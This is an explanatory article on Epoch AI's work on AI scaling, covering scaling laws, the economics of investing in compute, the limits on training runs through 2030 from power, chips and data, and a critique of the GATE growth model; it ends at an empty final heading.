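# Epoch AI on whether returns to compute justify continued AI scaling

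## If each gain in capability costs several times more compute, why might it still be worth buying?

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in machine learning to forecast how the technology will develop. Seven people, including Jaime Sevilla and Tamay Besiroglu, started it in 2022. In its founding announcement, it said it aimed to support AI strategy and improve forecasts of systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of its work is about compute, the computing power that AI uses.

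Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A training run is the one-off computation that produces a model. During the run, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took around 2e25 FLOP, or 2 followed by 25 zeros. Inference means running the finished model to do work, and its cost recurs with every use. In an August 2024 report on whether training could keep growing through 2030, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and spending on training runs about 2.5-fold.

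Whether such growth is worth continuing depends on the returns to compute, which can mean either the capability gained from extra compute or the money that capability may then earn. People who call the returns poor usually mean capability, while those who want to keep building usually mean money.

### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's loss to the compute, data and parameters used in training. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word or word-fragment in text it has not seen. The best-known early version came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When they divided compute well between a bigger model and more data, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore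 cut loss by about 11%, since ten to the power −0.05 is 0.89. A year of fourfold growth in compute would cut it by a little under 7%.

That exponent is history, and other models and datasets give other slopes, but the shape has lasted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, has the same power law with a floor added:

loss = L∞ + A / C^α

Here C is compute, A is a constant, α is the small exponent, and L∞ is a level of loss that no amount of compute can get below. Only the loss above L∞ shrinks as compute grows, so total loss falls more slowly than the exponent alone would suggest. The textbook describes the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, so it may not hold when extended by several orders of magnitude.

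Loss has tended to follow a power law, though people often call these returns logarithmic. Under the 2020 power law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining error, taking it from 100 to 89, then 79, then 71. In a logarithmic relation, each tenfold increase instead adds the same number of points to a score, taking it from 40 to 50, then 60. OpenAI's 2024 charts for its o1 model showed this second pattern, with scores on a mathematics competition rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute.

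The philosopher Toby Ord drew on both cases to set out the worry in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the 2020 exponent means that the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Halving the loss therefore takes twenty doublings of compute, a factor of about a million. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly 70 times the compute of the model before, and Ord points out that in most of life one would expect at least a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. He reads the scaling laws as proof of "poor but predictable scaling". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he acknowledged that developers had already managed one such halving, but said that another would need a million times more compute again and that the one after that would probably be "game over". In February 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum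 posted Ord's whole series on the subject and opened *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* to debate it.

Better algorithms partly offset this. Ord cites Epoch's estimate that they reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Raw compute also grows fourfold each year, so effective compute (raw compute multiplied by a factor for algorithmic improvement) grows about twelvefold. Ord replies that better algorithms only lower the constant in front of the curve and don't change its steepness. That is mathematically correct, but a buyer may still care a good deal about a constant that falls by two thirds every year.

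However, loss doesn't measure how useful a model is or how much revenue it will earn. Ord concedes that financial returns might rise very fast with small gains in technical quality, and analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, note that a small improvement may unlock a valuable capability. On the 2020 exponent, ten times the compute makes a model 12% more accurate, so revenue would have to rise as the twentieth power of accuracy to grow tenfold as well. Revenue from a product could rise that fast for a while if customers ignored it at one level of reliability and bought it in bulk at the next, but it is hard to see this happening across a whole market for long.

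But an investor does not need revenue to grow as fast as compute. Suppose a developer can replace a $1 billion training run with a $10 billion one, and the 12% gain in accuracy brings in an extra $20 billion of profit before the cost of training. The developer spends $9 billion more and still comes out $11 billion ahead. Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, then colleagues at Epoch, mainly base their case for scaling on the size of this payoff.

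### The size of the prize

Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year. Epoch AI argued in the 2024 report that if developers could build AI that effectively substitutes for human labour, spending trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of those earnings would make economic sense. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), a commentary on Epoch's economic model GATE, uses a figure of about $50 trillion, but the difference hardly affects the argument. An investor who puts up $1 trillion and wants a 10% annual return needs $100 billion of profit a year, which is one six-hundredth of $60 trillion. If the investor thinks the project has only a one in ten chance of success, the profit needed if it succeeds rises to $1 trillion a year, or one-sixtieth.

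The wage bill is an imperfect measure of the market, though, because it depends on the price of labour, which cheap AI labour would push down. Competing AI firms would have to pass much of the gain to their customers, so nobody should expect to collect anything close to $60 trillion simply by being able to do the work.

Besiroglu and Erdil's deeper point is about what happens to the economy once investment can produce labour. A factory owner can reinvest profits in a second factory, but reinvestment can't double the number of adult workers by next year. It could add AI workers much faster, because a developer can train one system and run as many copies as the available chips and electricity allow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments about what would follow. It defines explosive growth as gross world product, the value of everything the world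 produces in a year, rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. Growth in recent decades has been around 3% a year.

Their leading argument comes from growth models in which research raises productivity. In its simplest form output is

Y = A·K^β

where A is productivity and K is the stock of everything that investment can buy, now including AI workers. More output pays for more K and more research, and research raises A. Growth feeds on itself whenever β plus a measure of the returns to research exceeds 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put the returns to research at about 0.32 for the US economy, even allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That leaves β needing to exceed only 0.68, and the usual assumption, that doubling all the physical inputs doubles output, would make it 1.

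Explosive growth could also come without any new technology, if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu combined an estimate that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second with 2023 hardware prices, and got a cost of about $15,000 for the computing equivalent of one worker. In their model, an economy that saves and invests 20% of its output, about what Western countries have historically saved, then grows more than 30% a year. They acknowledge that this result is sensitive to their assumptions. A brain estimate ten times higher raises the cost to $150,000, and their formula then requires the economy to save everything it produces. But they expected hardware costs to keep halving about every two and a half years, which would offset that tenfold increase in just over eight years. They left out the cost of robots and any rise in chip prices from the extra demand.

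Automating most tasks might be enough for explosive growth, even if people still do the rest. In their equations, output rises a hundredfold when 90% of tasks become almost free, assuming people do the other 10% and tasks depend moderately on one another. If people do 25% and the dependence is much stronger, output rises only eightfold. Whether either increase counts as explosive depends on how many years it takes, and they consider the case for partial automation their least robust argument.

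Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections, judging five "unlikely" to block explosive growth and four "very unlikely". The five include regulation, the difficulty of getting AI to reliably do what its users want, and shortages of land, energy or capital. The objection closest to Ord's worry is that some tasks might need vastly more compute than others, so that automation takes many decades. They answer that the largest plausible gap anyone had suggested between AI with a noticeable effect on the economy and AI that can do everything was about ten orders of magnitude of training compute, and that bigger budgets, better chips and better software would together close it in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. Their answer doesn't cover what a ten-billionfold increase would cost or who would pay for the early part of it.

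Their conclusion is more cautious than the models' predictions. Given near-complete automation by AI, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not. They call any probability below 20% unreasonably low, but warn against high confidence in either direction because the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. An earlier report by Tom Davidson, which the review cites, tentatively put the probability at 30% under a similar condition. All of these estimates assume that AI can already do nearly everything, so someone who doubts that more compute will get it there can still accept them.

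How much compute is worth buying also depends on what work the AI does. Many heads of AI companies expect the largest benefits to come through research and development (R&D). Erdil and Matthew Barnett, another Epoch researcher, disagreed in Epoch AI's 2025 *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They estimated that R&D accounted for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, and capital accumulation for about half. The United States spends some 20 times more on labour in general than on labour in R&D. They also didn't think research would be easy to automate first. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, while the rest required things like laboratory work, equipment or coordination with other people.

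Erdil and Barnett consider the objection that research benefits many people besides those who pay for it, so spending on R&D understates its value. They answer that even if R&D explained all the productivity growth that capital and labour do not, published estimates would give it about half the weight of labour in output. AI that improves AI is a harder problem for their view. If software could speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips, developers might need far less new compute than the broad-automation view implies. Erdil and Barnett think a shortage of compute for experiments would soon stall this loop, but they admit that nobody has a good estimate of how severe the effect would be. If they are right, the money will come from automating hundreds of millions of ordinary jobs, which takes enormous amounts of compute for both training and inference.

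In April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) acted on this view by announcing Mechanize, a start-up whose stated aim was to enable "the full automation of the economy". They described their market as the $18 trillion a year that US workers earn and the $60 trillion that workers earn worldwide. Fortune reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and that Besiroglu and Erdil would follow within a month or so. Some people on social media questioned Epoch's integrity over the move. Mechanize sells leading AI labs simulated workplaces in which AI models practise tasks and receive grades, and has started with software engineering. The 2023 review and the 2024 report predate the company, but the three men had a stake in automation when they made later statements about its value.

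### Pricing an earlier arrival

In Appendix F of the 2024 report, Epoch most explicitly tries to quantify how much would be worth spending. It estimates how much consumption people would give up each year to have full automation arrive in 20 years instead of 30.

Epoch AI supposes that everyone consumes a constant amount c each year until automation arrives, and an infinite amount afterwards. Each year's consumption gets a score of −c^(−γ), where γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The score is always negative and climbs towards zero as c grows, so the years after automation score exactly zero, the best possible, and a lifetime's value is just the discounted sum of the leaner years before it. The sum starts at year 0, so waiting until year 30 means 31 lean years. At a discount rate of 2% they weigh as much as 23.3 undiscounted ones. Waiting until year 20 means 21 lean years,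 with a weight of 17.3. The ratio of the two weights is 0.74, and with γ = 1 people would be equally content with the long wait at full consumption or the short wait at 74% of it. In general,

share of consumption given up = 1 − [(1 − β^21) / (1 − β^31)]^(1/γ)

with β = 0.98 for the 2% rate.

So the earlier date is worth 26% of consumption every year until then. Americans consume about $18.75 trillion a year, and Epoch puts the annual sacrifice at around $4.7 trillion (26% is closer to $4.9 trillion). Over two decades, that adds up to roughly $100 trillion before discounting. People who paid this much would end up no better or worse off than if they had waited.

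The answer depends a good deal on the inputs. The share falls to 14% if γ is 2 and rises to 45% if γ is 0.5. With γ back at 1 and a discount rate of 5%, it is 17%. Any of these would be a vast sum, so very large spending could still make sense, even though the exact figure is uncertain. Epoch also mislabels γ as the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption from one year to another. In its formula, that elasticity is 1/(1 + γ), or 0.5 when γ is 1. An elasticity of 1 would require γ to be zero, and as γ approaches zero the formula implies that people would give up everything they have, because the calculation involves infinite consumption.

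Epoch describes the assumptions as aggressive and offers the result as an illustration. The largest assumption is that the extra spending would bring automation forward by ten years, from year 30 to year 20. The formula doesn't relate spending to the date of automation, and diminishing returns put in doubt whether more compute could bring it forward that far. If compute would otherwise double every year, having year 30's compute in year 20 means having a thousand times as much as would otherwise be available then. If all the extra spending gained only one year, from 30 to 29, the same formula would justify giving up 2.3% of consumption, or about $440 billion a year in the United States, less than a tenth of the headline figure.

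The calculation also measures what a whole society would pay. It represents society as a single consumer who enjoys all the gains from automation and never loses a job to it. A company can earn only what customers will pay after competitors have pushed prices down, so a $1 trillion training run that would be a bargain for the world could still bankrupt the company that paid for it. Potlogea and Ho suggest that individual AI firms may capture only a small fraction of the benefits they create.

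## Could training runs keep growing through 2030, and at what cost?

A company that expects a giant training run to pay for itself still needs electricity, chips and data, and it can't get them quickly just by spending more. In its August 2024 report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI asked whether enough of them would be available for training runs to keep growing until then.

Epoch started from the existing trend. Meta had just trained its model Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8e25 FLOP, and training compute for leading models was growing 4.1-fold a year. Six more years at that rate gives

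3.8e25 × 4.1^6 ≈ 2e29 FLOP

which is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. GPT-4 itself took 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could produce only rudimentary text.

Epoch then estimated the largest training run that each of four possible constraints would allow on its own by 2030. It chose a low, a middle and a high value for every uncertain input, such as the growth of data-centre power, and ran a simulation that drew random combinations from the resulting distributions. The tightest constraint sets the overall limit. Some inputs move together in the simulation. If power supply grows quickly, chip production tends to as well, since investors who buy chips also have to power them. Epoch assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one company could use only 10% to 40% of the available chips or data-centre power.

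The ranges below are 80% intervals, so Epoch gave the true value a one in ten chance of falling below each range and the same chance of falling above it.

| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, across several data centres | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
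| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | (a limit on speed) | 3e30 to 1e32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

### The four constraints

Power came out as the tightest. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself and about 1,700 with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030. Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would double the work per watt again, and a run that lasted three times as long would need only a third of the power at any moment. Together these savings divide the requirement by 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:

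27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 MW

Epoch rounds this to 6 gigawatts (GW), about 200 times the power Llama needed. US data centres together drew about 20 GW on average in 2024, and a large aluminium smelter uses up to about 1 GW.

Epoch expected the largest single campuses to have between 1 and 5 GW of power by 2030, so a developer would probably have to train one model across several sites. Chips already process separate pieces of each batch of data and then combine their updates to the model, which they can do over long fibre-optic cables. Epoch projected that US data-centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, and the best-supplied company might put 26% of that into a single training run. That run would have about 8 GW, slightly more than the trend requires.

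Companies could also pay for new power plants. Epoch estimated that by 2030 the power supply would cost about 40% as much as the chips it served, so the expense alone probably wouldn't stop them. Delays might stop them, because transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years to complete and new plants had recently been waiting about five years to connect to the grid. Epoch therefore left any such rapid construction out of its estimate.

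Chips were the next tightest constraint. The shortages were in advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and in the high-bandwidth memory itself. Silicon was not scarce, since making two million H100s would take only about 5% of the capacity of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch expected chip output to grow by 30% to 100% a year. A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the computing power of that many H100s. If one lab could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Epoch's median projection was much higher, with 100 million available for the single run.

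The estimate for data was the least certain. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Epoch put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla scaling, is to use 20 tokens of data for every parameter in the model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so with D tokens the largest run is

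compute = 6 × D × (D / 20) = 0.3 × D²

All the text on the web would therefore support about 7.5e28 FLOP, less than half of what the trend requires. Images and video might add the equivalent of several hundred trillion tokens, though Epoch was unsure how much they would help a model to reason. Because compute rises with the square of the data, a 50-fold uncertainty about data becomes a more than thousandfold uncertainty about the size of the run. Epoch left out synthetic data, which AI models generate. It guessed that relying on such data would roughly double the compute needed but might remove the data limit altogether.

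Latency is the unavoidable delay in passing data through a model. Each batch must pass through the model's layers in order, and the next batch can't start until the model has learned from the last one. Epoch considered a model with 700 trillion parameters, which by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens each. On Epoch's assumptions, the model would have roughly 900 layers, each adding at least 120 microseconds to every batch. One batch would then take about a tenth of a second and the whole run more than nine months, however many chips the developer owned. But this run would use 6e31 FLOP, 300 times the trend figure for 2030, so latency is a distant problem even if slower connections between servers lower the limit somewhat.

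Taking the four constraints together, Epoch concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, so the trend could continue without interruption. This is not certain, because the ranges for power, chips and data all begin below 2e29. But even if power limited the largest run to 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of that size and the bottom of the range for power, developers would be only about 20 months behind the trend.

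### What a run of that size would cost

Epoch examined only whether such runs were feasible. It explicitly left open whether companies or governments would pay for them, though it thought this plausible.

Epoch estimates that the chips for a three-month training run of 2e29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion. The run would need 30 million H100-equivalents. If performance per chip improves by 44% a year, about 3.4 million of the chips on sale in 2030 would do the same work. An H100 cost around $30,000, and if prices rise by 10% a year, each new chip would cost about $53,000. The total is roughly $180 billion, which Epoch rounds up. Spreading the run over six months would halve the cost.

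The developer still owns the chips when the run ends, so $200 billion is much more than the run would cost. If the chips stayed useful for four years, a three-month run would use up a sixteenth of their value, or about $12 billion. Most published estimates of training costs follow this logic, including those in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which estimated costs for up to 45 models in three ways. The first method spread the purchase price of the hardware over its life and added energy, the second used the price of renting the same chips from a cloud company, and the third included research staff's pay. By the first method, the cost of the final training run for the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues found that chips and staff were the largest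 expenses for models such as GPT-4.

Their figure is close to the 2.5-fold growth in spending that Epoch used in the 2024 report. The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew more slowly, 1.9-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Training runs were also getting about 20% longer each year, which would account for most of the difference.

In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that training costs would grow 2.5-fold a year. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts that growth at 3.5-fold, and growth in training compute at fivefold. Over six years, the higher rate would multiply costs by about 1,800 rather than 240. So even if training runs stay on or ahead of schedule, their costs are growing faster than Epoch assumed.

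### The record to late 2026

The evidence on training runs has become patchy. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's database with estimated training compute above 1e26 FLOP. As of September 2026, the largest known run was still the one for Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 5e26 FLOP. The 2024 trend implied about 1.6e26 FLOP in 2025 and 6.4e26 in 2026. Grok 4 was therefore well above the trend when it came out, but no known run has yet reached the 2026 figure.

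Larger training runs may well have gone unreported, because companies now disclose so little. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter article from May, describes the data on leading closed models after early 2025 as limited. Epoch's estimate of fivefold annual growth, with a 90% interval of four to six, covers the whole period since 2020, so it could easily hide a slowdown over the past year or so. Starting from Grok 4, training compute would need to grow only about threefold a year to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

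Data centres are easier to track because they appear in satellite images and their owners have to apply for permits. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. By November the largest known data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about half that computing power. Epoch AI estimated its electrical capacity at 1.1 GW and its capital cost at $35 billion. Campuses had reached the bottom of Epoch AI's range for 2030 about four years early, although a 6 GW training run would need more than five sites like New Carlisle.

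If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 to train one model for six months, at the 40% efficiency Epoch assumes, the run could reach about 1.9e28 FLOP. That is nearly 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and the 2024 trend doesn't reach it until after 2028. So a lack of hardware probably isn't limiting training runs at the moment. However, SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and the largest data centre need not operate as a single training cluster. Epoch expected no significantly larger data centre until the second half of 2027, when construction should begin to catch up with the trend.

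The supply of chips has grown about as fast as Epoch forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush to buy H100s. Epoch's 2024 forecasts for chip output and chip performance together implied annual growth of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold, so the actual rate is in the upper half of that range. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. If sales keep growing at this rate, the total will pass 100 million during 2027, well before a 2e29 FLOP run would need that many.

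In September 2025, Epoch published *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, with much the same forecast as before. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would take about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion. Epoch was less worried about data this time, because developers had begun using text that models generate themselves to train them to reason. It thought the most credible reasons for a slowdown were a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

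Epoch AI also acknowledged that it expected training compute to grow faster than the world's installed computing capacity, at four- or fivefold a year compared with 2.3-fold. This was possible for a time because a leading training run occupied just 2.5% of that capacity in 2025. If runs stay the same length, fourfold growth would have a single run occupying 40% of the world's capacity by 2030, and fivefold growth would require more than all of it. Longer runs would occupy a smaller share because they would need fewer chips at once.

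### A growing share of the world's chips

The same arithmetic applies to the companies that train the models. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of data-centre power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that, allowing for better chips, OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold a year, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, whereas the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's share of the total has been growing, and Anthropic's probably has too.

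They could do this because most AI chips were being used for other things. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together with Anthropic, xAI and the leading labs inside Google and Meta, it probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran services such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media, or went to smaller AI developers. Epoch calls these estimates tentative, since only OpenAI had published its total power capacity and the figures for Google and Meta involved a good deal of guesswork.

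Epoch AI illustrated how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep expanding their compute faster than the world's stock grows. If they together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. The latest spending figures also suggest a rising share. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, both faster than the growth in new chip capacity.

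Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Epoch AI calculated that keeping up fourfold annual growth in compute from then on would require this spending to more than double every year, even as chips became better value. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling alone would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thought this possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically by then. Otherwise, the labs' compute would grow more slowly, perhaps from around 2029. It would still grow because even flat spending adds new and better chips each year.

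## What does the GATE model say the world should invest, and can that be believed?

Even spending $8 trillion on AI in 2030 would be modest by the standards of Epoch's economic model GATE, which puts the best level of investment for 2025 at about three times that amount. Epoch released the model in March 2025, along with a website where anyone can change its settings. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the equations.

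GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) models a loop in which investment buys effective compute, effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output funds more investment.

### From investment to effective compute

Investment can go into more chips, or into research on better chips and better algorithms. Hardware and software progress follow the same equation:

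growth rate of efficiency = θ × E^(−φ) × R^λ

E is the efficiency reached so far, measured as computation per dollar for hardware and effective compute per raw FLOP for software. R is annual research spending, and θ scales the equation to match the pace of progress in 2025. Since λ is 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. Progress also slows as E rises, because the easiest improvements come first. The default settings cap hardware efficiency at 100,000 times its 2025 level and software efficiency at 10,000 times, with growth tapering off as each approaches its cap.

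If research spending keeps growing, efficiency eventually grows λ/φ times as fast, until the caps start to limit it. Epoch AI's documentation for the model gives this ratio as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, but the exponents in the paper imply about 1.8 and 0.4. The difference matters for software because progress can feed on itself only if the ratio is above 1.

In GATE, chips get more expensive the faster the world tries to add them. At the default settings, chips cost ten times their normal price when they are added at a rate of 100% of the existing stock a year. With Epoch's starting values, raising spending on chips from $200 billion a year to $25 trillion would buy only about four times as many chips.

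Compute can then go to training or to inference, and within limits one can substitute for the other:

reach = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

With m at its default of 2, a model trained on 1e30 FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference compute can do what a model trained on 1e31 FLOP could do, because the square root of 100 is 10. It needs the extra inference compute every time it performs a task that would otherwise require the larger model. By default, inference compute can be multiplied by at most 100,000, which is equivalent to about 316 times as much training compute. Tasks beyond that limit require a larger training run.

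### From effective compute to automated work

The model's most important assumption is how the share of tasks that AI can do depends on effective compute. Let C be the reach calculated above, C₀ the level at which further automation begins, and T the level at which AI can do everything. The share is 10% below C₀ and 100% above T. In between,

share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

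The default for T is 10^36.5, or about 3e36 effective FLOP. It comes from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Users can choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41. The default C₀ is about 4e30, so automation is spread over six orders of magnitude, and each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points of automation.

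This relation is logarithmic, like the one between compute and o1's mathematics scores, but nobody has measured it for the whole economy. Epoch chose a straight line because it was simple. On this line, the 2e29 FLOP training run that Epoch thinks feasible by 2030 could automate about 44% of all tasks, assuming tenfold better software and as much inference as the model allows. Grok 4 falls short of C₀, so it would automate nothing beyond the model's initial 10%.

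GATE then combines the work done on all tasks into a single labour input:

labour input = (average over tasks of (work on each task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that tasks complement one another, so a shortage in one limits output across the whole economy, which economists call a Baumol effect. For example, a builder with unlimited architects still can't finish more houses without more bricklayers. Epoch set ρ at −0.65, roughly the middle of published estimates. The table applies the equations to an extreme case in which AI labour is unlimited on every task AI can do, and people do the rest. Its last two columns compare labour input with an economy that has no automation.

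| Tasks AI can do | Effective compute needed (FLOP) | Maximum labour input if workers move to the remaining tasks | Maximum if they can't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8e31 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 2e33 | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 3e34 | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 90% | 7e35 | 350 times | 35 times |

Each row needs about 21 times as much compute as the row above. If workers can move to other tasks, these successive steps multiply the maximum labour input by 2.4, 3.7 and 16. Returns to compute therefore diminish when measured in tasks but increase when measured in output, because each newly automated task removes a bottleneck and frees people for the tasks that remain. This is much of why heavy early investment pays off in GATE.

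### The planner's choice

In the GATE model, one imaginary planner decides each year how to divide the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, and AI investment, and how to divide compute between training and inference. The planner aims to maximise people's consumption over time, discounting the future by 5% a year and giving less weight to an extra dollar as people get richer. By default, it knows in advance exactly how automation will unfold. The equations are too complicated to solve on paper, so a program guesses a 160-year plan and repeatedly improves it.

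In the results Potlogea and Ho reported in June 2025, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is nearly a quarter of gross world product and about 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. World output in the model grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it becomes explosive, at over 30% a year, once AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho had expected Baumol effects to restrain growth for longer.

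The size of the investment is less surprising given Epoch's 2024 report, which calculates what people would give up for earlier automation. Under the report's formula and GATE's default preferences, full automation in 20 years instead of 30 is worth about a third of consumption every year until then.

The growth figures depend on the investment figures. If automation stopped at 30% of tasks, an economy growing 20% a year would reach the 2.5-fold limit in the table within about five years. Growth continues only because the planner invests enough to keep automating more tasks very quickly. If the world invests far less, growth should be slower at every level of automation, even if the rest of the model is right.

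### Adding frictions

Epoch built three optional frictions into the model to make its behaviour less extreme. One reduces the apparent payoff from research, because developers can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes the planner unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. The third stops workers from changing tasks when AI takes over their own.

When Potlogea and Ho had the model's planner treat research as if only a tenth of the money had any effect, investment in 2025 barely changed. They then added a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks, and investment fell from 24% of gross world product to about 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion. With all three frictions, output grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies at their 20th-century peaks. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

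These tests are weaker than they look. The first friction applies to research but not to chips, and it leaves out competition between AI companies. The second makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go, but not about how much compute each step takes. In this run, the optimistic possibility is also the true one. An investor in 2025 had good reason to be uncertain about the whole curve, including whether T was 10^33 or 10^41.

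### Does the gap show underinvestment?

Epoch doesn't treat the near-term figures as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho call the default growth path "far too aggressive to be plausible" and consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), had already described the immediate jump in investment as unrealistic and advised readers to take the results qualitatively. One reason is that the model's planner can move a quarter of the world's output into AI in its first year, without being constrained by existing budgets, contracts or political opposition.

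Even so, Potlogea and Ho think the results should make people at least somewhat more inclined to believe that the world invests too little in AI. They offer several reasons investors might hold back, including fear of future regulation or taxes, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and a tendency to assume things will carry on as normal. They also acknowledge that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see, and say they can't tell which explanation matters most. They add that any case for more investment has to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

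This inference is weak because the planner invests $25 trillion only because it expects automation to repay the money quickly. Epoch rejects the growth the model predicts for 2027, so it should also have little confidence in the investment the same assumptions justify. If those assumptions need only a modest correction, the best level of investment might still be well above the actual one. But we can't tell from the model how large the correction should be, because its most influential inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude.

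On their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried changing those inputs. Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens, which delayed the surge in growth by only a year, from 2027 to 2028. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings on the website and still got 10% growth in 2030. They considered this a defect, since a model of this kind should allow for a future in which growth doesn't take off, though one could also take it as evidence that the result is robust.

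Before studying the model, they put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and they hardly changed that estimate afterwards. Benzell supposed that about a quarter of work could be automated without new physical equipment. On that assumption, AI would have to automate that entire quarter by 2027 for growth to come close to 20%.

Fradkin nevertheless guessed that the world probably does underinvest in technologies with as many uses as AI, because their inventors capture so little of the value. This older argument doesn't depend on GATE, and it doesn't show that investment should be in the trillions of dollars. In the other direction, Benzell noted that rival labs duplicate one another's training runs, so he would divide the model's training compute by five.

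### What the model leaves out

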